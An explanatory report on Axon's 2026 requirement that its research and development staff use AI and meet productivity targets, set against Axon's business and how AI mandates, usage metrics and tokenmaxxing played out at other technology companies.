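# Axon's AI mandate and productivity targets for research and development staff

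## What is Axon, and what was reported in October 2026?

On 14 October 2026 the business magazine Fortune reported that Axon Enterprise, the maker of Taser weapons and police body cameras, was requiring its 2,200 research and development staff to use AI and had set productivity targets for them. The article, John Kell's *Taser maker Axon is mandating AI use to speed up work* (2026), draws on an interview with Jeff Kunins, Axon's chief product officer and chief technology officer, who has a stake in the policy's success.

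Kell's article covers Axon's AI mandate, a rule that staff must use AI tools in their work, and criticism of what Axon sells to the police. Some of that criticism concerns errors in the output of Draft One, a product that uses generative AI to turn body camera audio into a first draft of a police report. Generative AI is software that has learned patterns from a very large body of existing material and uses them to produce new text, images, sound or computer code on request. Earlier in October, the Los Angeles City Council had voted to delay a trial of Axon's license plate readers on the city's streetlights.

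Kell noted that most of the public anger about police surveillance was at another company, the camera maker Flock Safety. But Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, had told investors in August that "the critics aren't all wrong", and had compared the mood to the backlash that followed the first Tasers. Kunins told Kell that Axon's technology is meant to make both the police and the public more accountable.

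The AI that Axon's developers use at work is separate from the AI in Axon's police products. An engineer can use AI to write software for a camera that has no AI in it. The two are connected because the staff under the mandate also develop the disputed products. Kell's headline presents the mandate and the scrutiny as happening at the same time, but leaves open whether either affects the other.

### From stun guns to software

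Smith founded the company as Taser International in an Arizona garage in 1993. The plan was to take an electrical weapon that a NASA scientist had invented and redesign it so that police forces would accept it. The company has sold more than a million Tasers, which use electric current to immobilise people.

In April 2017 Taser International changed its name to Axon, the name of its unit that sold cameras and the software for managing their footage. The company still earned most of its revenue from weapons. According to Reuters' *Taser Changes Name in Shift to Software, Services for Police* (2017), weapons had brought in $202.6 million of the previous year's $268.2 million in revenue, mostly through replacement cartridges. Evidence.com, the online service where police departments store and manage video and other evidence, had brought in $11.7 million.

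To change that balance, Smith offered police officers a free body camera and a free year of Evidence.com. Cameras produce hours of footage every day, which a department has to store and handle as carefully as physical evidence. So when the free year ended, many departments would presumably sign a subscription, typically for five years. Axon would spend money early to win the customer and recover it slowly. Smith predicted that few departments would leave after five years on the service, but Reuters pointed out that the company had sold software in earnest only since 2012 and had little data to support the prediction.

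The company is now about ten times as large. In its annual report for 2025, Axon (2026) gave revenue of $2.8 billion, with software and services making up 43% of it. Weapons and body cameras remain at the centre of the range, and around them Axon sells:

- drones, and equipment for detecting and stopping other people's drones, under the Dedrone brand;
- license plate readers, which it introduced in fixed form in 2025;
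- Fusus, a system that brings live video from more than 300,000 community cameras to the police;
- software for emergency call centres, which came with its purchases of the companies Prepared and Carbyne;
- Axon Assistant, an AI tool on the body camera that translates conversations and answers officers' questions about department policy.

Axon still sells mainly to police forces and other public agencies, but it has begun to sell small body cameras to shops and hospitals.

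### How subscriptions earn money

In its letter to shareholders of 5 August 2026, Axon (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $1.6 billion from its subscriptions, up 39% in a year. This figure is the monthly income from licences, warranties, storage and similar services, multiplied by 12.

The second is net revenue retention. Axon takes what its customers from a year ago now pay for software and warranties, and divides it by what they paid then. New customers do not count, and customers who have left lower the figure. In August it was 126%, so existing customers were paying about a quarter more than a year before. Axon also reported that it loses almost no customers, which suggests that Smith's 2017 prediction was right.

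If few customers leave and last year's customers pay a quarter more, most of the increase must come from departments adding users or buying more software. One option they can buy is the AI Era Plan, a subscription package of Axon's AI tools. Customers booked about $750 million of it in 2025, its first full year. Smith told shareholders that no Axon software product had ever sold as fast.

A booking is an order, and Axon counts the full value of the contract, even if it runs for many years, the customer can end it early, or it includes periods the customer may decline. The $750 million booked for the AI Era Plan was about a tenth of the $7.4 billion that Axon booked across all its products in 2025. Axon's total backlog of orders was $15.1 billion in mid-2026, and it expected to deliver between 20% and 25% of that within a year and most of the rest over the following ten years. Much of the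 money from the AI Era Plan was therefore still to come.

This business model gives Axon a reason to keep releasing new features. A department that signs a five-year contract for a fixed set of tools pays roughly the same each year, so Axon earns more from that department only by selling it something else. Software that runs on a camera the officer already wears costs little to deliver. Axon reported that only about 30% of its customers were on premium subscription plans, which left plenty of room to sell more. Smith also described the AI Era Plan as both a package and a promise, so customers who have paid for it will expect the package to grow. In the same letter, Smith conceded that every competitor can buy the same leading AI models. If so, Axon's advantage has to come from its devices, its data and what its developers build on top of them.

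Axon may not need new features to keep its existing customers. In 2017 Steve Dyer, an analyst at the investment firm Craig-Hallum, told Reuters that Taser had a virtual monopoly on electric weapons and described its customers as a captive audience. A department with years of evidence on Axon's servers would find it awkward to move, even if the software had not improved lately. Axon is probably under pressure to release features quickly more because it wants to sell upgrades than because it fears cancellations.

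Development is also one of Axon's largest costs. The company spent $209 million on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, or 23% of revenue, while its net income for the quarter was $29 million. If AI allowed the same staff to do 10% more work, the extra work would be worth about $21 million a quarter at Axon's current costs. This rough estimate assumes the extra work is useful, but it gives an idea of why an executive would care how fast a 2,200-person team works.

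### Results before and after the report

When Kell's article came out, Axon had been growing quickly for years. Revenue rose from $1.2 billion in 2022 to $2.8 billion in 2025, and the second quarter of 2026 was the tenth in a row with growth above 30%. In February, the company aimed for growth of 27% to 30% in 2026, according to Morningstar's *The maker of Taser stun guns says it's becoming an AI company*. It raised that range to 30% to 32% in its first-quarter letter in May (Axon, 2026), and to 32% to 34% in August.

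On 15 October, the day after the Fortune article, Axon (2026) announced a set of new contracts under a headline citing "significant momentum" in its sales to the federal government. Three weeks later, it reported third-quarter revenue of $908.6 million, up about 28% from $711 million a year earlier (Axon, 2025), which ended a run of growth above 30%. Axon also lowered its full-year growth forecast to about 30%. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Axon Enterprise Q3 2026* (2026), which cites the company's filing with the US securities regulator, Axon attributed the change to delays in three federal deployments of Dedrone, its counter-drone equipment, together worth about $130 million.

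The figures fit that explanation. The middle of the August range implied 2026 revenue of about $3.70 billion, and the new forecast was $3.61 billion to $3.63 billion. The gap of roughly $80 million is less than the value of the delayed orders, so the outlook for the rest of the business seems to have improved slightly.

Axon's shares still fell 18.4% straight after the results, according to FinancialContent's *Axon (NASDAQ:AXON) reports sales below analyst estimates in Q3 2026 earnings* (2026). They had closed at $382.56 on 5 November, after falling that day amid heavy losses across the stock market. On 6 November they traded at about $324, their lowest price in a year, according to Walen (2026) in *Axon Enterprise (NASDAQ:AXON) Hits New 12-Month Low on Disappointing Earnings*. Craig-Hallum cut its rating from "buy" to "hold" the same day, according to Walen (2026) in *Axon Enterprise (NASDAQ:AXON)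 Stock Rating Lowered by Craig Hallum*.

None of this shows whether the AI mandate is working. The shortfall came from late deliveries of equipment to government customers. Software and services, the part of the business that depends most directly on fast development, grew 43% in the third quarter, compared with 36% in the second. That growth isn't evidence for the mandate either, because much of the revenue comes from contracts that customers signed earlier for products that already existed. Investors also had other news to consider, since Axon announced a $1.2 billion investment in the drone maker Skydio along with the results. 24/7 Wall St. put the debt that came with the deal at about $1.15 billion.

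### AI tools for programmers

Much of what a company like Axon develops is software, and programmers use generative AI in two main ways. The first is a coding assistant, which suggests how to finish a line or offers the next few lines while the programmer types. The programmer sees each suggestion as it arrives and accepts, changes or ignores it.

A coding agent works with much less supervision. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a fault that customers have reported, and the agent searches the code for the likely cause, makes a change, runs the tests and tries again if something fails. This can take minutes or hours. The programmer then receives a proposed change, which may cover many files that nobody watched the agent edit.

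Both kinds of tool process text in tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and 100 tokens are about 75 English words. AI companies usually charge for each token a model reads or writes. An agent uses far more tokens than an assistant because it reads so much code and so many test results. An employer can therefore see from the bill roughly how much AI its staff are using, but not whether the work was any good.

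In code review, a colleague of the person who submitted a change reads it before it goes into the product, looks for mistakes and security holes, and asks for corrections or approves it. Many companies now have AI tools do a first pass, but a person other than the author usually still gives the approval.

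## What does Axon require of its research and development staff, and why?

Kell reports two obligations, to use AI and to meet productivity targets, but the terms that would matter most to an engineer are not established: how large the targets are, when staff must reach them, how Axon measures progress, and what happens to someone who falls short. It is also unclear when the AI mandate began, which tools count, and whether it also applies to departments such as sales, since Kell ties only the targets to research and development.

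Productivity normally means output for a given amount of work, so Axon's targets probably concern what teams deliver rather than how often they use AI tools. But employers use the word loosely, and some may treat AI use as a measure of productivity because use is easier to count.

A single target for the whole team would be harder for some developers to meet than others, because they work on evidence software, electrical weapons, cameras and counter-drone equipment. A coding agent might fix a fault in a web page within an hour, but a new Taser cartridge still has to go through physical tests that can't be rushed. The team's total output would also be a poor measure of productivity. If the 2,200 staff include engineers who joined when Axon bought Prepared and Carbyne, total output rose when the deals closed, without anyone working faster.

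Axon's second-quarter spending on research and development comes to roughly $95,000 per team member, or $380,000 a year. That is well above a typical engineer's take-home pay, presumably because it also covers share awards, prototypes, equipment and outside contractors. The estimate divides spending from April to June by the team's headcount in October, so the true average was higher if the team grew over the summer. Axon's total headcount in October is not established, so the team's share of all staff is also unknown.

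### What Axon told investors in August

Ten weeks before Kell's article, Axon's president, Josh Isner, described a gentler approach. According to the *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he told investors on 5 August that Axon had begun flattening its organisation a little over a year earlier to give more power to the people closest to the work. He said Axon had also invested in AI tools for its own teams, but had not rushed to deploy every tool "or ask people to use AI for the sake of using ...".

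Because of its last six words, that sentence means only that Axon doesn't ask its staff to use AI pointlessly. An employer could say the same and still require AI wherever it expects the tools to help.

Isner said the rollout had led to regular hackathons, which are short events where staff try to build something new, and to recognition for teams that found ways to move faster. This doesn't sound much like a mandate, because hackathons and recognition mostly reward people who are already keen. A mandate would also apply to an engineer who tried a coding agent, disliked the results and went back to writing code by hand.

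The two accounts are consistent if Axon's targets measure finished work, because staff would then be using AI to get something done. If the targets measure how often staff use the tools, Axon is close to doing what Isner said it had avoided. Axon may instead have tightened its policy between August and October. Kell's word "productivity" is weak evidence that the targets measure finished work.

Isner told investors that the new way of operating was working, and credited it with much of Axon's ability to keep raising its expectations. This is hard to check from outside because Axon removed layers of organisation and introduced AI tools over the same period, while demand for its counter-drone equipment was surging. Any of these could have improved the results, and Isner gave no figures that would separate their effects.

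### How much faster do Axon's teams work?

The boldest claim comes from Axon's chief executive, Smith, who wrote of "teams delivering multiples of their original roadmaps" in the shareholder letter that opens the company's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). A roadmap is a team's plan of what it will release and when, so delivering multiples of it would mean finishing at least twice the planned work.

Smith didn't say which teams had done this, or how many. Most of the letter is about AI, but Smith didn't explicitly credit AI tools with the extra work. A team can also beat its roadmap by planning cautiously, or by releasing several small features instead of one large one. The claim is therefore weak evidence of a productivity gain, though it does suggest that Axon compares what its teams deliver with what they planned. Axon could base a productivity target on that comparison. The target would work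 less well once staff knew they were being measured this way, because teams that help write their own roadmaps would have a reason to promise less.

The annual report dates from April 2026, about six months before Kell's article. If teams were already delivering multiples of what they had planned, it is odd that Axon needed to compel anyone. The mandate may already have been in force by then, or the gains may have been concentrated in a few enthusiastic teams and a mandate would be a way to reach the rest.

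In May, Isner told investors that Axon was building one of the products customers had proposed at Axon Week, a customer event that drew 3,000 people in April, according to Axon's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Axon aimed to release it to every customer who had attended "in the next couple months". Isner wanted to show that Axon could now turn an idea into a working product very quickly.

This is more useful than Smith's claim because it has a rough deadline, and thousands of customers would know whether Axon met it. Nobody mentioned the result on the August call. Even a success would be little evidence of the normal pace of work, because a company can put its best people on one small product it has publicly promised. A new body camera, or a change to the software that stores a department's evidence, would be a harder test.

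Axon may also be using AI to build software at customers' sites. On the August call, an executive said that the staff Axon sends to customers used to install cameras and connect them to police record systems, but have now started to build things on site "using our AI tools". The phrase could refer to the products Axon sells or to the tools its own engineers use, so it is uncertain evidence of how Axon develops software.

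### The internal AI platform

Staff who must use AI need approved tools. This matters more at Axon than at many software companies because its servers hold police evidence that an engineer could not simply paste into a public chatbot.

In a job advertisement, Axon describes an internal platform on which its engineers and analysts can build their own AI tools. The person hired would write starter kits, templates and training material for these staff, and work with a group called Corporate AI. They would also help define good practice in areas including writing instructions for a model and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. Engineers would also get guidance on letting AI agents operate other software safely.

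The job includes security. Axon wants the new employee to control access to models and data and to manage API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to AI services. Anyone who steals a key can run up charges or perhaps reach private data.

The advertisement also asks for monitoring that can trace how people and programs use the AI services and detect anything unusual. The stated aim is to keep the systems healthy. The same records might show which teams use AI heavily and which hardly use it, so Axon could probably enforce a rule about AI use, though that doesn't mean it judges staff this way. To measure productivity, it would need other information, such as which features a team has finished and how many faults customers found in them.

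The platform is for analysts as well as engineers, which suggests that Axon wants its staff to use AI for more than programming. That would make sense if the mandate covers everyone in research and development. A product manager who never writes code could still use AI to sort through customer complaints or draft a specification.

### The reasons Axon gives

The only purpose Kell's headline gives for the mandate is speed. While explaining Axon's strategy to investors, executives have said much more about why speed matters to the company, but they did not mention a mandate in those remarks.

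One reason is customer demand. On the May call, Smith said that customers used to adopt new technology gradually and now want it immediately. At a meeting with police chiefs two years earlier, almost none had used AI, but when Smith asked another group that week, all of them were using it daily in their private lives. Isner praised Kunins and the development team for adding features to the AI Era Plan so quickly, and said Axon owed it to customers to keep doing so.

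The other reason is competition. Isner compared Axon to Secretariat, the racehorse that won the 1973 Belmont Stakes by 31 lengths, and said Axon wanted to be "accelerating ahead of everybody in AI". In February, one of Axon's leaders had told analysts that "we intend to lap the field". Morningstar attributes the line to Smith, but the Arizona Technology Council's *Axon stock increases after hours trading* attributes it to Isner.

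In the annual report, Smith presented this as a matter of survival, writing that AI would "break companies that are not ready for it" and that pulling back would guarantee failure. A chief executive who believes that is unlikely to let each engineer decide how much to use AI. Smith also wrote that nobody should be "more aggressive or more thoughtful on AI than Axon", but productivity targets quantify only the aggressiveness.

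### The reasons its position suggests

Axon's financial plans put little emphasis on saving money, though that is an obvious motive for asking more of the same staff. The company aims for $6 billion in revenue in 2028, a goal it reaffirmed in August, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. Morningstar reported that Axon also wants an adjusted profit margin of 28% that year, up from 25.5% in 2025. This measure leaves out interest, tax and some other costs, including share awards.

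On those figures, the costs that count towards the margin were about $2.1 billion in 2025 and could reach $4.3 billion in 2028. Revenue would grow to about 2.16 times its 2025 level and costs to about 2.09 times. Axon can meet its goal while roughly doubling its spending, which would let it hire many more engineers. Nobody on the August call connected AI tools with job cuts.

The cost of skilled staff is a more plausible motive. Much of that cost is share awards, which the adjusted margin excludes. Brittany Bagley, Axon's chief operating and financial officer, told investors in May to expect $590 million to $620 million in share-based pay in 2026, about a sixth of Axon's current revenue forecast for the year. Part of it depends on Axon meeting share-price and operational targets. The rest is ordinary share grants, which Bagley called important for hiring and keeping the best people.

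Bagley expected the total to stay roughly flat for the next few years while revenue grew. If Axon wants to develop more products without giving out more shares, it helps if each engineer can do more. A 10% gain across the team would be like adding 220 people without recruiting them. This reasoning has limits, because Bagley also expected the cost of the performance awards to stabilize, which may free up money for ordinary grants. Bagley did not mention AI tools in this context either.

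The strongest pressure probably comes from the number of products Axon has taken on. Smith admitted on the May call that the main presentation at Axon Week had run long because there was so much to announce. The new AI products included:

- Axon Vision, which picks out unusual events for the people monitoring an operation;
- Axon Guardian, which monitors a situation alongside officers and can call for help before they do;
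- Form One, which uses digital evidence to fill in forms, including those on other organisations' websites;
- Brief One, which is mainly for investigators, commanders and prosecutors.

Each of these will need bug fixes, security updates and new features for as long as customers use it. Axon also plans to sell some of its police tools to private companies. The work therefore grows with every release, which gives Axon good reason to look for tools that let the same people maintain more software.

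AI can help with only part of this work. In August, Isner said that Axon had brought Draft One to more countries and that each new country takes work because police reporting differs from place to place. A coding agent could probably produce a new report template in minutes, but someone at Axon would still have to find out what the police and courts in that country expect a report to contain and whether the draft meets those expectations.

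## How have AI mandates worked at other companies?

Since 2025, a number of large technology companies have told their staff to use AI, and several have since changed what they measure. The results have depended a good deal on the kind of target. A usage target covers how much staff use AI, such as the share who use it every week or the number of tokens they consume. An output target covers how much they produce, such as code changes or finished features. An outcome target covers results outside the team, such as fewer faults, faster delivery to customers or more revenue.

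### What the targets measure and miss

An employer can measure how much its staff use AI from its token bill, and in the first months a usage target can show whether they have tried the tools. But staff can meet the target without doing better work, by having a chatbot summarise emails they have already read or by leaving an agent running on a task nobody needs.

Software companies often measure output by counting merged changes, meaning code changes that have passed review and become part of the product. The count doesn't measure whether a change was large, useful or correct, and an engineer can raise it by splitting one change into three.

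The count can also reflect a real increase in output while the product becomes less reliable. *2× throughput, 2× failure rate* (Kirilov, 2026) describes a team of up to 11 engineers that adopted the coding agent Claude Code. Over 20 months, code changes per engineer rose from 6.8 to 13.9 a month, but the live product also broke more often. A manager who tracked only an output target would have missed the failures.

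The employer ultimately cares about outcomes, but they arrive late and have many causes. Revenue, for example, depends on prices, competitors and sales staff as well as engineers. Teams can also manipulate outcome targets. A team could choose easy projects, measure the time an idea takes to reach customers from a later starting point, or report fewer faults because it has stopped looking for them.

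This problem is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose that 8 people in a team of 20 use AI every week because it helps them. That 40% gives their manager a rough idea of how useful the tools are. The manager then sets a target of 90%. Ten more people start asking a chatbot to tidy up an email once a week, so the team reaches its target, but its next release still takes six weeks. The manager can no longer tell from weekly use how many people find AI useful.

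### Shopify, Duolingo and Coinbase

In 2025 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told employees that using AI was "a baseline expectation". Anyone who wanted more resources first had to show that AI couldn't do the job. By September 2026 Lütke was complaining about "slop grenades", according to *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work* (Osmonbekov, 2026). These are emails and code that someone generates with AI, barely reads and passes on to colleagues, who then have to find the mistakes. Lütke was objecting to careless use, and the expectation that employees use AI seems to stand.

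Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, has backed away further. In 2025 he announced that Duolingo would evaluate employees on their AI use and let a team hire only if it couldn't automate the work. In May 2026 he admitted that he had got carried away by good demonstrations. He said that when a company needs 1,000 stories for language learners, 20% of what the AI writes may be "pure slop".

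Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, enforced its mandate more harshly. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in a podcast interview in August 2025 that he had given engineers until the end of the week to start using AI coding tools. He then dismissed some who had no good reason for missing the deadline. An engineer could meet this usage target by setting up an account, so there would be nothing left to enforce once everybody had one.

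### Meta's change of course

Meta made AI part of its performance reviews. In November 2025 its head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" from 2026, according to The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025). The stated focus was results, and one executive told the staff building Meta's virtual worlds to use AI to "go 5x faster", as 404 Media's *Meta Tells Workers Building Metaverse to Use AI to ‘Go 5x Faster’* reported.

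In practice Meta also tracked usage. Early in 2026 it began requiring engineers to use AI, according to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Meta added token use to the hundreds of measures in its performance system, and some employees concluded that heavy use would earn them a good rating.

The result was tokenmaxxing, the practice of using as many tokens as possible to look productive. One Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's AI model Claude, which tracked token use among the company's more than 85,000 employees. It listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend", according to Munis (2026) in Fortune. Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that developers at Microsoft and Salesforce were also deliberately using extra tokens to reach usage figures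 that they treated as targets.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, warned in April that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it. At the start of September, the company told engineers in a memo that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*). Managers are now supposed to consider the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. Under the new review guidance, results that staff achieve without AI also count.

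By then, AI agents were helping with 93% of Meta's code changes, according to the same memo, reported by 龙. With usage that high, a target could do little to increase it, and Meta could no longer use the target to distinguish one engineer from another.

Meta calls the new guidance a clarification. Its spokesman, Tracy Clayton, told WIRED that the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance reviews. Some employees disagree, and both sides may be partly right, because a figure in the performance system can worry staff even if managers give it little weight.

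### The cost of tokens

Cost was a major reason for the change of mood. The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026) explains that individual subscribers pay a fixed fee and lose access when they reach a limit, but large companies also pay for every token their workers use. Summarising a meeting might take a few hundred tokens, while writing code for a new feature can take tens of thousands. The newest models also tend to cost more per token, and many employees had got used to choosing them for everything.

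Microsoft has limited how much its engineers can spend on AI, though it still wants to be an "AI-first" company, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. In June, the Financial Times reported that Google was restricting the tokens it provided to Meta, according to a Gizmodo article about Meta's change to its reviews.

These retreats are therefore weaker evidence against usage targets than they first appear, because a company might be pleased with what its engineers are producing and still object to the bill. The retreats do show that a usage target gets more expensive the better it works, unlike a target for fewer faults.

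### Amazon still counts usage

Amazon employees had an unofficial leaderboard, Kirorank, which some reportedly climbed by running agents on meaningless tasks. Amazon removed it in May 2026 amid concern about computing costs. On 27 October the company published new guidelines for software engineers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes them in detail. Token use was surging at the time, according to *Amazon tells software engineers that not every task needs AI* (Kobie, 2026).

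Terk Terkowitz, the senior engineer who wrote the guidelines, called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. He argued that turning them into targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complicated. An engineer whose work doesn't benefit from AI should document why and tell a manager, which Terkowitz described as a finding rather than a failure.

Unlike a plain usage target, that gives engineers a way to refuse AI without looking lazy. It could also save colleagues from repeating the same failed experiment. How freely engineers use this option will depend on their managers, since explaining why a tool didn't help takes more effort than running it and ignoring the result.

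Amazon still measures AI use, however. Terkowitz wrote that adoption figures "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and encouraged managers to find out why the lightest tenth of users on their teams use so little AI and whether the heaviest tenth produce more.

Terkowitz's correlation doesn't show that AI made anyone more productive, because energetic engineers may both try more tools and finish more work. The comparison seems a sensible way to decide whom to talk to, because it checks usage against results. But there is always a bottom tenth, however much everyone uses AI. Engineers who know that their manager will question that group have a reason to stay out of it, so some of the old incentive probably survives.

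### Block: heavy use and no faster delivery

Usage figures can mislead even when nobody is inflating them. At Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, about 90% of engineers were regularly using AI to generate code, according to *Building an AI Native Engineering Org* (Jones, 2026). The chief executive, Jack Dorsey, was convinced that they weren't using it at all, because nothing was reaching customers any faster. Angie Jones, who led AI adoption at Block, had the bills to prove that they were, but when she looked into it, she found that Dorsey was right that delivery hadn't sped up.

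Most engineers were using AI to complete lines of code, write routine code or answer questions. How they agreed what to build, checked the code and released it changed little. In *Building Sustainable Enterprise AI Adoption*, Yancey reports that an executive at Salesforce, another large software company, estimated that many developers spend only about 40% of their time writing code. If the same were true at Block, writing code twice as fast would free only a fifth of an engineer's week, and the finished code might then wait in a queue.

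In mid-2025 Jones picked 50 engineers from the most important teams, rather than trying to retrain all 3,500 at once, and asked them to spend 30% of their time getting AI to work for their colleagues. They first added files to each codebase describing how it was organised and which rules agents should follow, so that an agent's work would meet the team's standards no matter who used the agent.

They then connected agents to the tools where work already arrived, including the chat service Slack. In one case, engineers were discussing a possible bug in Slack when one asked the agent to investigate. It found the fault and offered three solutions, the engineers chose one, and the agent wrote the change. The whole exchange took about five minutes.

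This moved the delay to code review. Engineers were producing three or four times as many changes, and their colleagues couldn't read them all. Block had one AI system review each change and another fix the problems before a person looked at it. Jones said this helped but hadn't solved the problem.

After three months, AI-written code had increased 69% and changes that agents produced automatically had increased 21-fold. Engineers also reported a 37% increase in the time they saved, which is different from saving 37% of their time. *Building an Autonomous Engineering Org* (Jones, 2026) presents the same results without the starting figures, so the 21-fold increase may have started from only a few changes.

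None of these figures measures delivery to customers, which Dorsey had complained about. The best evidence on that is Jones's account of the first team to assign whole tasks to agents. She said the team ran out of planned work and twice had to take on more. Block later laid off nearly half its staff. Jones wondered aloud whether her programme had contributed, but had no evidence that it had. The layoffs make it harder to compare Block's speed before and after the change.

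### Intercom and Salesforce report large gains

Intercom, which sells customer service software, set an explicit output target in mid-2025. Fin's *2×*, an email to staff that the company published on a blog named after its AI product, gave the research and development team 12 months to double its productivity, measured as merged changes per engineer per month. The executive who wrote the email would have preferred to measure how long an idea takes to reach customers, but couldn't think of a practical way. He accepted that staff could game the count and that it was a poor way to compare two people, but wrote that the company would track individuals against the goal.

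Intercom first handed out AI tools with only marginal improvements, according to Scanlan (2026) in *How Building with AI Can Double the Throughput of Your Engineering Team*. It then started a programme in which it rewrote job descriptions to include AI use, assigned a full-time team to help everyone else, gave staff days to practise and standardised on Claude Code. It also set a target for the agent to drive more than 80% of code changes within six weeks.

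Salesforce gave Claude Code to all its engineers and removed all token limits. The table shows what Salesforce reported for April 2026 compared with a year earlier. It also shows the results in Fin's *2×* follow-up, which Intercom published nine months after setting its goal.

| Type of measure | Intercom | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Agents drive 93.6% of merged changes | More than 90% of engineers have adopted AI |
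| Output | Merged changes per head doubled in nine months | Merged changes per developer up 79%; work items per developer up 50.8% |
| Outcome | Time from idea to release down 39%; downtime from faulty code changes down 35% in 11 months | Customer-facing incidents per merged change down 47.1%; bugs linked to customer complaints down 46.7% per change |

Both companies are reporting on themselves and sell AI agents to other businesses, so they have a commercial reason to appear good at using them. Companies with disappointing programmes are also less likely to publish reports. Still, these reports are more useful than most because they include outcomes.

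There are a few reasons to question Intercom's figures. In its follow-up, Intercom divided merged changes by everyone in research and development, while the original goal counted only engineers. This matters little if engineers' share of the staff stayed the same. Intercom also says that output tripled over 16 months, but that period began about seven months before it set the target. In reply to a reader, Fin conceded that one comparison used the period when output was rising fastest.

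Better AI models also helped. Scanlan, an engineer at Intercom, gave much of the credit to a large improvement in the models around the end of 2025, which would have benefited even a company with no target.

There is less evidence that engineers inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller changes. According to Fin's *Webinar Q&A*, the average change got slightly larger as the number of changes grew, partly because agents write more tests. Intercom's engineers do have an incentive to keep changes small, because its AI reviewer is more likely to approve them. The reviewer was already approving 19.2% of merged changes without a human reading them, mostly changes of 20 lines or fewer.

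The gains were also uneven. Intercom's top 5% of engineers produced more than six times as much as the median engineer. Most of those who raised the average were spending over $1,000 a month on tokens, but some people spent that much without producing more. Amazon's managers are now supposed to look for roughly this pattern.

If each Salesforce developer merged 79% more changes and each change caused 47.1% fewer incidents, incidents per developer fell by only about 5%, so customers would have noticed little difference in reliability. But developers also completed about 50% more work items, so incidents per work item fell by roughly 37%. If the work items stayed about the same size, that is a real improvement, in contrast to the team Kirilov described.

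Salesforce's most striking example needs more caution because it compares days with person-days. One team moved 33 connections between programs to a new system in 13 days. Salesforce says the job would normally have taken 231 person-days, and it called the result 18 times faster. A person-day is one person's work for a day, so that figure is exact only if one person did the whole job. A team of three working for 13 days would have put in 39 person-days, making the job about six times more efficient, which is still a large gain.

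### The case for and against compulsion

The best argument for a mandate is that habits change slowly and early attempts can be discouraging. In Intercom's surveys, the most common reason developers gave for not trying new tools was lack of time. The team that Kirilov described used its coding agent half-heartedly for about five months, during which the typical review time rose from 5.3 to 22.8 hours. Engineers might reasonably have given up then, but the team carried on, and its output eventually doubled without slower reviews. An employer that expects such a setback can use a mandate to get people through it.

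Yancey, who led the AI effort among more than 1,300 Salesforce engineers, thought loud messages from leadership were necessary at first to draw attention to the tools. Company-wide adoption can also give engineers resources they can't easily create on their own. Block's instructions for agents took a lot of work to write, and that work is worthwhile only if many engineers use them.

Requiring AI use can also lead people to produce work that looks finished but that colleagues have to fix. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford surveyed 962 American desk workers in 2026 about "workslop", AI output that looks polished but needs redoing. Just over half admitted to sending it, and it was more common where the employer encouraged AI use, as Osmonbekov reports. The 38% who had received some spent 3.4 hours a month fixing it, by their own estimate. Encouraging AI use is milder than requiring it,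 though, and employers that encourage it probably get more AI output of every kind, good and bad.

Yancey said that AI use typically drops after executives first order it. He credited his team's steady usage rate of more than 95% to treating experiments with AI as professional development and relaxing deadlines to make room for them. Jones found that pressure from management had already put off some of Block's engineers, who listened more readily to a colleague they had worked with for years.

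On this evidence, a mandate probably helps most when the employer also supports employees through the change. Block and Intercom both took good engineers off their ordinary work to help everyone else, and Scanlan warned that without such support each employee has to solve the same problems alone. Neither company tried the support without the pressure, so it is unclear how much the pressure added. Intercom's success suggests that a usage target can be useful for a few weeks while people learn a tool, provided the employer then judges them on something else.

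### What would place Axon's targets

To place Axon's productivity targets among these types, an outside observer would need to know:

- what Axon counts, and whether it divides the total by engineers or by everyone in research and development;
- whether each person has to meet the target, or only the team as a whole;
- whether an engineer can say, as at Amazon, that AI doesn't help with a particular job;
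- what date Axon measures from, since better models alone may have raised output since then;
- which other figures managers see beside the target, such as faults that customers find or the time from idea to release.

Axon could set an output target for the whole team while individual managers watch who uses AI, and staff would then respond to whichever measure seemed to affect their own reviews. An outcome target would need to cover a longer period at Axon than at Intercom, because a customer service company may learn of a fault within hours, whereas an error in police evidence software might not be discovered until a case reaches court.

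## Does AI make product development faster?

AI helps programmers produce much more code, but the evidence that it helps companies finish more products is weaker, and those gains are smaller. Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Some compare how long a single task takes with and without AI, while others count what a developer produces in a month or what a whole company completes. A developer who finishes a task in half the time may not produce twice as much, because much of the week is spent planning, in meetings and reading other people's code. Even if all its developers write more code, a company may not deliver anything to customers sooner, as Block found.

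### How much time can faster coding save?

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and writing code takes 30 of them. The other 70 are spent deciding what to build, designing it, reviewing and testing the code, and releasing the product. If AI doubles the speed of coding, those 30 days become 15 and the project takes 85 days, or 15% less time. The team can then finish about 118 projects in the time it used to take to finish 100, so output rises by about 18%.

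Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 70 days would remain, and output would rise by only about 43%.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If coding takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the project takes (1 − p) + p/s of its former time. The result depends heavily on p, which Dubach (2026), a blogger, puts at 25% to 35%. At the Salesforce executive's estimate of 40%, doubling the coding speed would increase project speed by 25%, and instant coding would increase it by 67%.

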